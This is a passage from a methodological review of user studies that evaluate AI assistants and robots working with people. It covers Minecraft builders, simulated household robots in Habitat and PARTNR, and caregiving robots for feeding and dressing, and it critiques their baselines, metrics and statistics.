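The solo condition is the most valuable part of the design because beating a player's own solo performance is a real achievement. The imitation-trained assistant did so little, even after the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, that beating it proves almost nothing. The human helper's average of 4.0 shows that someone who can't see the blueprint can still help a lot, so the task itself doesn't prevent the new assistant from improving on its 3.1.

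But the only human helper was Micah Carroll, according to the acknowledgments, and he was lead author of the 2019 Overcooked study. He wasn't an author of the Minecraft paper, but he had worked with one of its authors and presumably knew what the study was for. He may have tried harder than an ordinary helper, and he could improve over 16 sessions while the trained assistants stayed the same. The interval of 3.5 to 4.5 reflects differences between participants, but not between possible helpers. Four helpers with four participants each would have needed no more participants and given some idea of how much the helper matters.

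Because participants build the same house five times, the solo and assisted builds are equally difficult and the ratio between them is meaningful. Using a new house for each condition would require correcting for differences in difficulty. The disadvantage is that participants build the house for the first time in the practice round, which isn't measured. People normally build a thing only once, with second thoughts and mistakes, and this is probably when they most need help.

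Boredom could also have affected the results. When the researchers recorded people building for an earlier part of the project, the houses were on average 80% complete after 10 minutes and 95% complete after 20, so five builds may well have taken more than an hour. By the fifth, a player is likely to welcome any assistant that helps finish the house sooner, or to stop caring about the blueprint and make more mistakes. Rotating the conditions spreads these effects evenly over the assistants, but boredom could still raise all the ratings. Comparing each assistant's ratings from early and late rounds would give only a rough check, with four people per position.

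I would also have preferred a two-sided test. Laidlaw and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction in actions and so needs weaker evidence to reach significance. With 16 pairs of results, the average reduction has to be 1.75 times its standard error in a one-sided test and 2.13 times in a two-sided test. The paper gives only p < 0.05, so readers can't tell whether the result would pass the stricter test. One-sided tests make sense when a change in the other direction is impossible or irrelevant, but an assistant that builds walls in the wrong place can easily increase a player's work, and anyone deciding whether to use it would want to know that.

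The intervals are also 90% intervals, and the usual 95% ones would be about a fifth wider. The new assistant would still lead the imitation-trained one, but its comparison with the human helper would be less certain. The best way to settle that comparison is to calculate the difference between each participant's ratings of the new assistant and the human helper.

The study has strengths despite these limitations. It is one of the few studies of trained assistants to include a solo baseline, a human helper and a hidden goal together. Laidlaw and colleagues have also published videos of two participants in all four conditions, so readers can see what the help looked like.

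### Judging recordings instead of playing together

People can also test a Minecraft agent without playing with it. In the BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, teams submitted agents for tasks such as making a waterfall or building an animal pen or a house. These tasks are hard to score automatically. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) calls human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" for them, because any automatic score would need a formal definition of success.

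The organizers recorded the agents in test worlds, then showed a paid contractor two recordings of different agents attempting the same task from the same start and asked which agent had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft uses to rank online players, turned the wins and losses into scores. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it took thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. *BEDD* (2023), which describes a dataset from the competition, explains that the judges compared agents instead of marking each one separately because it is hard to keep such marks consistent from one agent to the next.

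In 2022 the contractors also judged how human-like each agent looked, and both judgments counted toward the ranking, as *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) describes. This makes the scores harder to interpret, since an agent that completes the task mechanically can lose points to one that fails but looks more human. The winning agent still scored far below expert human players. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) lists its average as 0.73, compared with 2.17 and 2.43 for two experts.

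Recordings have practical advantages over live play. Many judges can watch the same recording without learning the controls, and a second laboratory can repeat the judging years later. The agent's performance also doesn't depend on who was playing that day.

However, the method doesn't test how well an agent works with a person, which matters most for an assistant. The BASALT agents worked alone, and an agent that builds a lovely house alone may be a terrible partner. A viewer has no plan for the agent to misunderstand, never has to walk around it, and can't correct it and see what happens next. Players in the house-building study noticed correction most.

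Researchers could combine the two methods by recording live sessions and showing outsiders two clips of the same player with different assistants. The outsiders might notice help that the player missed, such as a back wall the assistant built while the player was busy at the front, but they would be poor judges of whether the player wanted that help.

*MineCEraft* (2026) uses human players as a comparison group for language models. Both build to the same brief, such as a single-level house for an elderly wheelchair user, with doorways at least two blocks wide. In one task, the client asks for three rooms and then changes to four. Live studies of assistants could include similar changes, because a fixed blueprint doesn't test whether an assistant can cope when the person changes plans.

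### Building by instruction

In an older kind of study, one player knows the goal and another does the work. In *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, by Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, a person called the Architect sees a target structure and explains it by chat to a second person, the Builder. The Architect can watch but can't place blocks. The study's 509 conversations, all between two people, became the standard material for training and testing artificial Builders.

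In this task, as in the house-building game, only one player knows the goal. But the Builder has to understand instructions, while the assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues gets none and has to learn from what the person does. Because the Architect can't build, there is no solo baseline and no normalized action count.

Many of the tests involve no live person either. In the task that *BAP v2* (2025) refines, the model receives the record of a human game up to a point where the human Builder placed or removed blocks, and has to produce a suitable set of actions for that point. The test is easy to run and exactly repeatable, but any correction in the record, such as the Architect writing "too much overlap unfortunately", is about the human Builder's mistake. No one corrects the model's own mistakes, so the test can't show whether the model would recover from them or keep misplacing blocks.

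### Recent studies with live partners

Since 2025, several teams have had people play Minecraft with assistants that run on large language models and take requests by chat. These studies differ from the house-building study mainly in what they compare the assistant with.

| Study | People | Assistant | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16 | trained builder, no chat | building alone, another assistant, a human | actions relative to building alone, ratings |
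| Sun and colleagues | 30 | GPT-4 Turbo | typed commands | ratings of experience and usability, logs |
| Mohan Doss and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4o | nothing | failed subtasks, exit survey |

In *Talking-to-Build*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) paid 30 people 15 euros each to complete 12 tasks, six by chatting with the assistant and six by typing exact commands with coordinates. Half the tasks were simple, such as changing the weather, and half were complex, such as constructing a small building. People rated the experience of chatting higher than typing commands, 3.36 to 3.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. The overall difference in usability wasn't significant, and for complex tasks the two methods scored almost the same.

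The logs are harder to interpret. In the chat condition, people issued 41% more commands per session and took 21% longer. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but they also report that people often had to wait and then retry their requests, which would increase both numbers. In the house-building study, extra actions counted as extra work. Researchers who use such counts should decide before the study whether a higher number is good or bad, and a record of which commands were retries would have helped here. The comparison also can't show whether the assistant is better than ordinary play, since most people don't build in Minecraft by typing coordinates.

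In *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced players had more freedom. After some guided demonstrations, they made up their own requests, such as fetching a pickaxe from a place they had asked the assistant to remember. The assistant split each request into subtasks, asked at most one question if a detail was missing, and then acted. Software checked the result using only evidence from the game, such as what the assistant was carrying. Of the 216 subtasks, 71 (about a third) failed. Five of the eight players eventually got a failed task to work by simplifying it, adding details or guiding the assistant by hand.

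Requests that players invent are more realistic than a blueprint, and the study is a good way to find out what goes wrong. But it can't show how much the assistant helped, because there was no solo condition and, as Mohan Doss and colleagues acknowledge, their checks don't yet measure cost or efficiency. A task may be completed even though the player spent five minutes explaining where the furnace is and would have been better off doing it himself. The published counts also need some care. The five listed types of failure add up to 52 of the 71, and 44 tasks among eight players is 5.5 each, not the 4.9 in the paper.

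These studies stay small partly because they are hard to set up. The software for the house-building game needs an old version of Java and, for live play, a Mac or Linux computer. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, built a Minecraft testbed that runs in a browser, so researchers could recruit participants from the same websites as the Overcooked studies. It also lets people replay the session from their own viewpoint and the AI's, and ask a chatbot about what the AI did. In a study of first impressions, the questionnaire should come before the replay, because players who have seen the game from the assistant's viewpoint may become more forgiving of it.

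## People controlling a character in a simulated home

Researchers test AI help with housework in simulated homes with several furnished rooms. Housework is mostly walking, searching and carrying, and there is little of that in an Overcooked kitchen or on a Minecraft building plot. The person controls a human figure in the home, and the trained assistant controls a robot. This is cheaper and safer than putting a real robot in a kitchen with a participant, and other laboratories can repeat the test in the same homes.

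### How the tool works

A *human-in-the-loop tool* lets a person control the human character in a simulator while a trained agent controls the other character. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) describe one they built at Meta as part of a home simulator. A program controls the human character while the robot is learning. In tests with people, a participant controls the human character instead, using a keyboard and mouse or a virtual-reality headset.

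The robot is a simulated Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. Its policy (the trained network that makes its decisions) receives images from a depth camera, the positions of the robot's joints, and the distance and direction of the person. It uses these to choose the next skill, such as walking to an object or picking it up. Its inputs don't include what the person is planning or doing.

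The tool runs the simulation, the robot's policy and the keyboard controls on a server, while the participant's device only draws the scene and sends back the person's input. An ordinary web browser or headset can therefore show a home that it couldn't simulate itself. But every key press has to travel to the server, so a slow connection can make the person's character sluggish. This doesn't happen in Overcooked studies that run the agent in the browser.

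The tool also records each session and can replay it from any camera in the house. A researcher could use a replay to show outside judges a near-collision from the robot's viewpoint, or to count collisions again under a different definition, without inviting participants back.

### Thirty people and two objects

In the study by Puig and colleagues, 30 people used a keyboard and mouse to move two objects from one place to another in a simulated home. After brief practice with the controls, each person did ten of these tasks alone and ten with each of two robots, all in the same home. The researchers used a Latin square to balance the order of the three conditions.

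One of the two robots, Learn-Single, trained with one simulated partner that was learning at the same time. The other, Plan-Pop<sub>3</sub>, trained with three scripted partners that moved one object, the other, or both.

| Condition | Average steps | Relative efficiency | Objects moved by the robot | Tasks with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,253 | 100% | none | none |
| With the single-partner robot | 937 | 134% | 36% | 12% |
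| With the three-partner robot | 1,015 | 123% | 44% | 13% |

A step is one tick of the simulator, so the count includes time spent walking or standing still, unlike the block counts in Minecraft.

*Relative efficiency* is the number of steps a person needs alone divided by the number the team needs, as a percentage. It is 134% (1,253 / 937) for the single-partner robot and 123% (1,253 / 1,015) for the three-partner robot. Anything above 100% means that the robot saved time, and two equally fast workers who split a job perfectly would reach 200%. A relative efficiency of 134% means that the team took 25% fewer steps than the person alone, not 34% fewer, and 123% means that it took 19% fewer.

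The formula printed in the paper does not produce its published results. It divides the solo steps by either the team's steps or the maximum number of steps allowed, whichever is larger. No task can run past the maximum, so the formula always divides by the maximum and the team's steps don't affect the score. If the limit were 2,000 steps, for example, both robots would score 63%. The published results fit dividing the solo steps by the team's steps, as does the paper's example of a team that halves the steps and scores 200%.

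People get faster when they repeat a task, so Puig and colleagues gave each person different tasks in the three conditions. Instead of calculating a ratio for each task, they used a statistical model to estimate the average number of steps in each condition, allowing for differences between people and between homes. New tasks are closer to normal life than the repeated house in the Minecraft study. One condition may get easier tasks by chance, but this should largely even out over 300 tasks per condition. A ratio of averages also can't show how many of the 30 people the robot slowed down.

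Both robots saved a statistically significant number of steps (p < .0001 for each). The 95% confidence intervals for working alone (1,021 to 1,533 steps) and with the single-partner robot (763 to 1,147) overlap, but they are wide partly because people and homes differ, which matters much less in a within-subjects comparison. The difference between the two robots was not quite significant (p = .053), so the study doesn't settle which one saves more time.

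### Why the people deserve some of the credit

The robot that moved fewer objects had the higher efficiency, probably because the single-partner robot had learned to focus on one of the two objects and leave the other to its partner. This works badly with a simulated partner that goes for the same object, but a person can see where the robot is heading and fetch the other one. Puig and colleagues report that people quickly adjusted their plans to what the robot seemed to be doing and moved aside to let it pass. People and robots completed every task they did together.

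The 134% therefore measures what a robot and an adaptable person can do together. It would probably be lower for someone who is distracted or can't easily turn round and go to another room.

Studies need to report collisions as well as efficiency because a robot can become more efficient while colliding more often. In a simulated test, Puig and colleagues removed the robot's ability to make small movements, such as stepping back to let someone through a door. The robot then finished sooner but collided more often, so it would have seemed better if they had measured only steps.

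The task leaves out much of real tidying. The robot had the locations of both objects and their destinations from the start, and on-screen markers pointed the person toward them, so nobody had to search. Objects sat on open surfaces, never in drawers, and the two partners couldn't talk. In the paper's main experiments, the robots also had a map of the house and picked things up instantly and perfectly. When the researchers gave the three-partner robot more realistic skills in simulation, its success rate with familiar partners fell from 78% to 42%.

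### A thousand chores and 129 people

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same simulator for longer chores given as written instructions, such as taking the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates. Some tasks require the objects to end up next to each other, or include a step that only the human character can do, such as washing a dish. The players know the layout of the house but have to look for the objects.

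To run the study at scale, the researchers moved the server to Amazon's cloud and let participants join through a browser. An annotation company recruited 129 non-expert adults in the United States. They used a keyboard and mouse, and a small window in the corner of their screen showed what their partner could see. A task took three to five minutes on average.

People did the same 1,000 tasks in four conditions. In the first, one person worked alone. In the second, two people waited in an online lobby to be paired, then worked together, with one controlling the human character and the other controlling the robot. In the last two, a language model controlled the robot. It read a text description of the rooms, the furniture, the objects found so far and the previous actions, then chose the next action. One of these conditions used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers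 inside a model). The other used a smaller model with 8 billion, which the researchers had trained further on the larger model's successful runs.

| Team | Average steps | Relative efficiency | Work done by the robot | Extraneous effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | 100% | none | 9% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 129% | 59% | 15% |
| Person and larger model | 4,268 | 71% | 16% | 12% |
| Person and smaller model | 3,443 | 88% | 26% | 13% |

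The relative efficiencies are calculated from the steps. The robots did 16% and 26% of the work, but people took longer with them than alone.

In the two-person condition, where a person drove the robot, the robot did 59% of the work and the team finished 22% sooner than one person alone. The robot's body and the tasks therefore allowed a good deal of help, which the language models failed to provide.

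### Work taken over, and work wasted

Chang and colleagues measure *task offloading*, the share of all completed subtasks that the robot finished. An average task has 4.7 conditions to satisfy, so the robot with the larger model satisfied a little less than one per task and the other robot a little more than one.

A robot can take over work without saving any time. Suppose a person alone puts away five toys in five minutes. With a robot, the person puts away four and the robot one, but the person also spends a minute waiting to see which toy the robot will pick up and another minute searching a room the robot has already cleared. Task offloading is 20% because the robot put away one of the five toys, but relative efficiency is 83% because the job took six minutes instead of five.

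Whether time or effort matters more depends on the user. Someone in a hurry would be better off without this robot, but someone who finds bending and carrying painful might gladly accept an extra minute if it meant picking up one fewer toy. A study for such users should also count the person's own actions, as the Minecraft study did, because waiting for a robot takes time but is much less tiring than doing its share of the work.

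*Extraneous effort* is the share of successful actions that bring the task no closer to completion, such as moving an object the task doesn't mention or repeating something the partner has already done. The measure covers both partners, so even a person working alone scores 9%.

Wasted actions don't explain the slowdown here. Two people working together wasted 15% of their actions, compared with 12% and 13% for the two teams with a language model, and were still the fastest. People who start in different rooms and search at the same time will sometimes duplicate work, but they save far more time than they lose. The measure also counts only successful actions, so it misses the time a person spends waiting to see what the robot will do. A designer who suspects that coordination is the problem would need to measure that waiting separately.

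People working alone picked up their first object after 2,459 steps on average. Teams with the smaller model took 2,165 steps, so they were almost 300 steps ahead at that point but lost the lead later. Taken literally, the solo figure means that four fifths of the task had passed before people picked anything up. This seems a lot for tasks with several objects, so another laboratory should check how the number was calculated before using it for comparison.

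### The other thousand tasks

Chang and colleagues also ran all four conditions on a second set of 1,000 tasks, the test set. People took 3,938 steps alone, 3,403 with the smaller model (a relative efficiency of 116%) and 4,080 with the larger model (97%). This time, the robot saved people time when it used the smaller model. Chang and colleagues write that the slowdown appears in the test set too, but their published averages show only a small slowdown, and only with the larger model.

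The teams with robots performed about the same on both sets. The results differ because people working alone needed almost 900 more steps on the second set. The researchers think its tasks are harder, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the teams with robots didn't slow down too. Perhaps a robot is more useful on hard tasks, or the people who did the second set alone were less practiced. In each set, the difference between working alone and working with the smaller model is about four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance if the tasks count as independent. A safer conclusion is that a human partner helped in both sets, the larger model helped in neither, and the smaller model's effect depended on the tasks.

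The rule for repeated attempts makes the comparison harder to interpret. People could try each task up to three times and were told what had gone wrong after each failure. The researchers kept the successful try, or the most complete one if all three had failed. Someone on a second attempt may already know where the objects are, which lowers the step count. Any condition that led to more retries would have benefited more from this. Reporting the first attempts separately would have removed the problem.

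The rule also raises the success rate. People working alone succeeded on 93% of the first set, but if tries were independent, a 59% chance of success on each would produce that figure. Chang and colleagues compare the 93% with 30% for language models. The models got one attempt and relied on imperfect object recognition and unreliable robot skills, while people saw a clear picture and could pick things up by pressing a key. With reliable recognition and skills, the larger model and a simulated partner completed 73% of tasks.

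Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a robot running a current model would perform. *PARTNR* is now most useful as a study design to copy, because it includes a solo baseline, a human partner controlling the same robot, and enough tasks to detect modest differences.

### Later studies with few people or none

Tests of household helpers with people go back at least to the Watch-And-Help challenge of 2021, in which the helper watches one demonstration of a chore, works out the goal and then helps. In a 2023 successor, the helper had to work out the goal while the person was already busy. Puig and colleagues mention both as earlier evaluations involving people. The simulator used for the 2021 challenge had human figures but no robots, so researchers couldn't use it to study how people react to a robot's body in a narrow hallway.

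Much of the work that followed *PARTNR* has used simulated people. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models perform PARTNR's tasks, rather than how much they help a person. In *COOPERA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how a robot could learn someone's habits and help them over several days. They point out that keeping a real robot in a household for that long raises ethical, safety and cost problems, so the robot's main partners were language models with invented personalities and daily routines, acting inside Habitat 3.0.

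The researchers brought in six real people for one check. These participants chose objects and activities from lists and typed their answers, which the researchers found easier to build and use than keyboard control of the figure. The robot then tried to guess what else each person would need, and it scored about the same as with simulated people. This is some evidence that it can infer what a person is trying to do, but the check could not measure time saved because nobody had to walk around the robot or wait for it.

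The next study in this line, *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), used ten simulated people and no real users to test a robot that can ask a question before it acts. The researchers say this setup allows a clear and fair comparison, and they rely on earlier checks by Ma and colleagues as evidence that simulated people are realistic. Those checks covered daily routines, such as whether a simulated person's plans resemble those of a real person with the same traits, but not how people respond to a robot's questions.

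He and colleagues score the robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the average number of questions it asks per occasion. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks one question on every second occasion scores 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.53. One that is right only 60% of the time but never asks scores higher, at 0.60. Every question counts the same, whether it is the first of the morning or the tenth, and the simulated person always answers correctly. Real people give vague answers, change their minds and get irritated. A study with a dozen of them could show whether the penalty is roughly right.

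In *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) give cost as the reason for generating conversations instead of collecting them from people. Their agent finds its way around a building by asking a remote guide for directions. Collecting 2,000 conversations between people had cost about $7,500, or $3.75 each, because two people have to be online and paying attention at the same time. Generated conversations cost less than a fifth of a cent each. The saving is a reasonable argument for generating training data, which an agent needs in huge amounts. It is a weaker argument for leaving people out of the final test, since 100 conversations at the same rate would cost $375.

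Other researchers want tests they can repeat exactly. In *HODAgent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study indoor service robots rather than household robots. They replaced the customer with a program that has four personalities, including one that is short of time and one that needs step-by-step guidance. In 15 of their 164 test cases, the program interrupts the robot while the robot is walking. A human participant would never interrupt at exactly the same moment twice, but a study with people could do something similar by asking each participant to change the request at a fixed point in the task.

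*InteractiveWorld* (2026) had three people carry out tasks in a simulator with four newer assistants. Teams with the best assistant passed 42.6% of the tasks, and teams with the worst passed 21.3%. With 36 tasks per person, the results are enough to tell a good assistant from a poor one for these three people, but three is too few to say much about anyone else. The study also had no solo baseline.

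### Browser or headset

The two large Habitat studies used a keyboard and mouse, although the tool supports headsets. This is a sensible choice for questions about time and the division of work, because a fair comparison between four conditions may need hundreds of tasks, and researchers can reach many people quickly through a browser.

A headset is better when the question is about how it feels to share a room with a robot. On a flat screen, a robot that comes round a corner too fast is a minor nuisance, while in a headset it is life-sized and may make the person flinch. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) used virtual reality to study how people and several robots might talk to each other while cleaning an apartment. Each one-hour session needed four participants, because people played the three robots as well as the resident. This is a cheap way to find out what people would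 say to a robot before anyone has built one, but it doesn't test a trained assistant. (Virtual reality also has a use in testing physical care, where the robot has to touch the person.)

| Study | How people took part | What it leaves out of real housework |
|---|---|---|
| Puig and colleagues | keyboard and mouse | searching, drawers, conversation |
| Chang and colleagues | keyboard and mouse in a browser | physical effort, conversation with the robot |
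| Ma and colleagues | typed choices | moving around, waiting, getting in the way |
| *Towards Natural Language Environment* | virtual reality | a trained robot |

None of these setups reproduces the physical effort of housework. Carrying a laundry basket upstairs takes a few key presses or controller movements, so a robot gets no more credit for taking over the heaviest jobs than the lightest ones. Tests with a physical robot come closer to reproducing that effort, but on a smaller scale. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), 18 people did household tasks with a real robot, all across a coffee table.

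### What the partner is doing

The window in the corner of the screen in *PARTNR* showed people what their partner saw, even from another room. Few real homes have this. It probably helped people avoid repeating the robot's work, which would make the robots look more helpful than they would be in a house without cameras. But a commercial robot could easily send its camera view to a phone, which would make the window realistic.

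The choice should follow from the product the study is meant to represent. If that isn't settled, researchers can show the window to half of the participants and compare the two groups. They also need to decide what the robot can know. The automated tests by Chang and colleagues updated the list of known objects with whatever either character could see. The robot therefore learned about a cup as soon as its partner looked at it, which a real robot could do only if the person wore a camera.

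### Practice with the controls

People who have never steered a character through a three-dimensional house bump into furniture and lose their way. This slows them down in every condition, and it can also inflate the robot's score. For example, a practiced player might need 1,000 steps alone and 900 with a robot that takes over one errand. A beginner might need 2,000 steps alone but only 1,500 with the robot, if it takes over the errand where the beginner struggles most with the controls. Relative efficiency is 111% for the practiced player and 133% for the beginner. The robot scores higher with the beginner partly because it spares them from using difficult controls, a problem they wouldn't have in a real home.

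More practice solves this, but counterbalancing doesn't. Participants in *PARTNR* watched a video, read guidelines and completed four tutorial tasks before each experiment, plus another in the same house. At three to five minutes a task, that is 15 to 25 minutes of practice. A fixed amount will still be too little for some people and tedious for others. Researchers could instead let participants start the experiment once their solo times stop improving between practice tasks.

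### Whether the clock runs while the robot thinks

A language model needs time to choose an action. The software can wait for the model when its partner is simulated, but when a person controls the partner, the researcher has to decide whether to pause the simulated home or keep it running while the model chooses.

This choice may explain much of the difference between the two robots in *PARTNR*. In automated tests, the larger model took 4.55 seconds per decision and made about 15 decisions per task, or roughly 70 seconds in total. The smaller one took 0.53 seconds per decision and made about 13, or 7 seconds in total. Based on the length of the tasks with people, the simulator ran at very roughly 14 steps a second, so it would run almost 900 steps in the extra minute the larger model took. When working with people, the larger model's teams took 824 more steps than the smaller model's, although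 the two had needed nearly the same number with simulated partners (3,295 and 3,229).

The close match is partly luck. People keep working while the robot stands still, so not every second it waits delays the team, and the larger model ran on more powerful hardware in the study with people. But the direction of the result agrees with Chang and colleagues, who think a fast answer matters more to a human partner than a slightly better one. They couldn't separate the effect of speed from that of the extra training the smaller model had received. A simple way to do so would be to add a third robot that uses the smaller model but waits four seconds before each action.

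Researchers should pause the simulation while the robot decides if they want to measure how well it chooses, and let time run if they want to know whether it would help today. Pausing makes sense, for instance, if they expect faster hardware by the time anyone buys the robot. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) let time run in a pilot study with five graduate students, and used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to keep the delay short. With either method, laboratories should publish the delay per decision along with the steps, so that others can work out how the robot would score on a faster computer.

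## Testing caregiving robots in virtual reality and in person

A robot that feeds, dresses or washes a person has to touch them, often near the eyes or inside the mouth, and the person may be unable to push it away. It can therefore injure them, whereas a robot tidying a simulated home can bump into its partner without hurting anyone.

The people who need such a robot are also hard to find. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a Georgia Tech team tested a feeding robot with nine able-bodied students in two weeks, then took five months to recruit eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Researchers don't want to use a session with one of these people to find a basic hardware fault, such as a loose cable.

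Researchers therefore usually work in stages. They train the robot in simulation, sometimes let people try it in virtual reality, and then test it in a laboratory, first with able-bodied volunteers and then with people with disabilities. The last tests take place in someone's home. Each stage costs more per participant and gives the researchers less control than the one before, so they try to find as many faults as possible early. Not every project follows this order. The Georgia Tech team took its robot to the home of Henry Evans, a man with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs), two months before the students tried it.

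### Four kinds of care in virtual reality

Assistive Gym is a simulator for training caregiving robots. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) connected it to a virtual-reality headset so that a real person could take the place of the simulated patient. The participant sits in a real wheelchair or bed that matches the virtual one. The headset's position sets the height of the virtual body and the angle of its head and waist, and two hand controllers move its arms.

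Before building this system, the team trained eight policies entirely in simulation, one for each combination of four tasks and two robots. The tasks were feeding, giving a drink, scratching an itch and washing an arm in bed. The robots were the PR2, a large two-armed machine on a wheeled base, and the Jaco, a single arm. Training each policy took 50,000 attempts of 20 simulated seconds each. The simulated patient was a man or woman of average height who held one pose throughout each attempt.

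Some of these policies failed badly when lab members tried them in the headset. In scratching and washing, the robot's hand often didn't move any closer to the person's body. The team traced much of this to the simulated patients, who came in only two heights and never bent at the waist. Erickson and colleagues then trained new policies on simulated patients with torsos of 50 to 70 cm for men and 44 to 64 cm for women, and waists that bent up to 10 degrees in any direction. In simulation, the new policies did about as well as the originals.

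Eight able-bodied adults aged 19 to 24 then took part in a formal study. Each completed 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for each combination of task, robot and policy, in random order. Feeding and drinking trials succeeded if at least 75% of the food or water reached the mouth. Scratching required 25 strokes near the itch, and washing required wiping off at least 30% of the markers along the arm.

| Task | PR2: original, simulation | PR2: original, people | PR2: retrained, people | Jaco: original, simulation | Jaco: original, people | Jaco: retrained, people |
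|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bed bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

With the original policies, both robots had an average success rate of 46% in simulation, but the Jaco did far worse than the PR2 with people. Retraining more than doubled the Jaco's average with people, although it got worse at feeding. The PR2's small gain came entirely from scratching, where it amounts to one or two more successes among eight people.

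Eight people did each kind of trial once, so every success rate should be a multiple of 12.5%. Rounding explains the 62% and the 63%, but it can't produce 45% or 42%, and the paper doesn't explain them. The main result would still hold if these figures were moved to the nearest possible values on either side, which would put the retrained average between 53% and 56% for the PR2 and between 34% and 41% for the Jaco.

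The robots failed at bed bathing every time, before and after retraining. With the original policies, participants rated the statement "The robot successfully assisted me with the task" 1.2 out of 7 on average for bathing. Erickson and colleagues don't give a separate bathing rating for the retrained policies. They report only that success ratings across all four tasks were significantly above the neutral 4, which a reader could easily take to include bathing. The reward score for bathing rose after retraining, from −87 to −18 with the PR2 and from −126 to −16 with the Jaco, so the robots probably came closer to the arm without wiping enough of it. Erickson and colleagues call the retrained policies reasonable on all four tasks, which seems too generous given that bathing never succeeded in 16 attempts.

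Participants also felt more comfortable and safer with the retrained policies, although the reported p-values come from tests that pool trials from the same people. The practice trials may also have favored the retrained policies slightly, because participants practiced only with a retrained policy before each task and had a chance to get used to how the retrained robots moved.

Virtual reality was a good, inexpensive way to discover that the simulated patients' bodies were unrealistic. It provides much weaker evidence about comfort and safety, because participants saw the spoon or washcloth arrive but didn't feel it. They couldn't report whether a contact hurt, even though the simulator could calculate its force. They also had to guess when responding to the safety statement, "I felt I would be safe if this were a real robot". Erickson and colleagues cite research on real bed-bathing robots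 from as early as 2010, but their own bathing results don't justify trying these policies on a real arm.

### Real sleeves and sore arms

*One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023) tests robot-assisted dressing with real people. A robot arm already holds the garment when the trial starts. The participant raises their right arm into a given pose and keeps it still while the robot pulls the sleeve over the hand and up toward the shoulder. The trial ends when the garment covers the shoulder, after 75 steps, after 15 steps without progress, or as soon as the participant wants to stop. The trial counts as a success if the garment covers a marker 80% of the way up the upper arm.

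The robot succeeded in all 50 trials with a manikin, then in 57% of 425 trials with 17 people aged 19 to 29. Part of this drop comes from the poses, because the manikin always held its arm much like the easiest of the five poses that people had to hold. But the robot did worse with people even in that pose. The researchers suspect that some arms differed in size or shape from those used in training, and that people moved slightly without noticing. Real sleeves also snagged on elbows, whereas the simulated cloth had stretched.

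Each participant did 30 trials, which left most with a sore arm, so the researchers used only five of the 30 to test a simpler policy for comparison. In the matched trials, the new policy succeeded 66% of the time and the simpler one 1%. Five trials per person were enough to show a gap this large, but a smaller gap would have required more participants or shorter sessions.

Soreness also matters in judging the robot, because if healthy people in their twenties get sore from holding an arm up for it, many people who need help with dressing won't be able to hold one up at all. Researchers can't discover this with a manikin or in a virtual reality session of 16 trials of 20 seconds each.

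In the more recent *Dressing in Motion* (2026), participants moved their arms instead of holding still while the robot dressed them in a vest, a shirt or a windbreaker. In one test they repeated the same movements for each method to make the comparison fair, and in another their movements were unscripted. The new policy succeeded in 89% of 252 trials and got better comfort ratings than the other methods. This success rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 57%, because the robot and the garments were different.

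Feeding robots went through a similar stage of testing. In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2016) had a PR2 robot feed yogurt to five able-bodied people. They also had Evans operate the robot over the internet to feed an able-bodied person. The remote test was a clever intermediate step because it let an intended user try the controls while someone else took the risk of being fed by the robot.

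In the later Georgia Tech project, the nine students completed 540 feedings. The lead researcher also ate with the robot on 22 days over nearly four months, and 16 of those 444 feeding attempts failed, with causes that included a camera fault, false alarms and a system freeze. Failures that happen about once in 28 attempts are easy to miss in a single session of 20 mouthfuls, so it makes sense for a researcher to find them by eating with the robot before inviting anyone else, though the researcher's opinion of the robot is very weak evidence of how good it is.

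### People with disabilities in the laboratory

The eight people the Georgia Tech team recruited were aged 23 to 72, a wider range than the students' 22 to 29. They came to the laboratory in their own power wheelchairs for about two hours. After safety training and three practice runs, they used a tablet to tell the robot when to pick up food, clean the spoon and bring the food to their mouth.

The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 feedings, and the only failure happened because someone pressed the stop button by accident. The reported total doesn't match the plan, which was for each person to eat 10 spoonfuls of yogurt and 10 forkfuls of fruit, or 160 feedings in all. Participants rated their comfort with the robot at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for their usual way of eating, and their independence at 4.50, compared with 3.25. These differences are large, but participants were comparing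 a new two-hour experience, with helpful researchers in the room, to years of ordinary meals.

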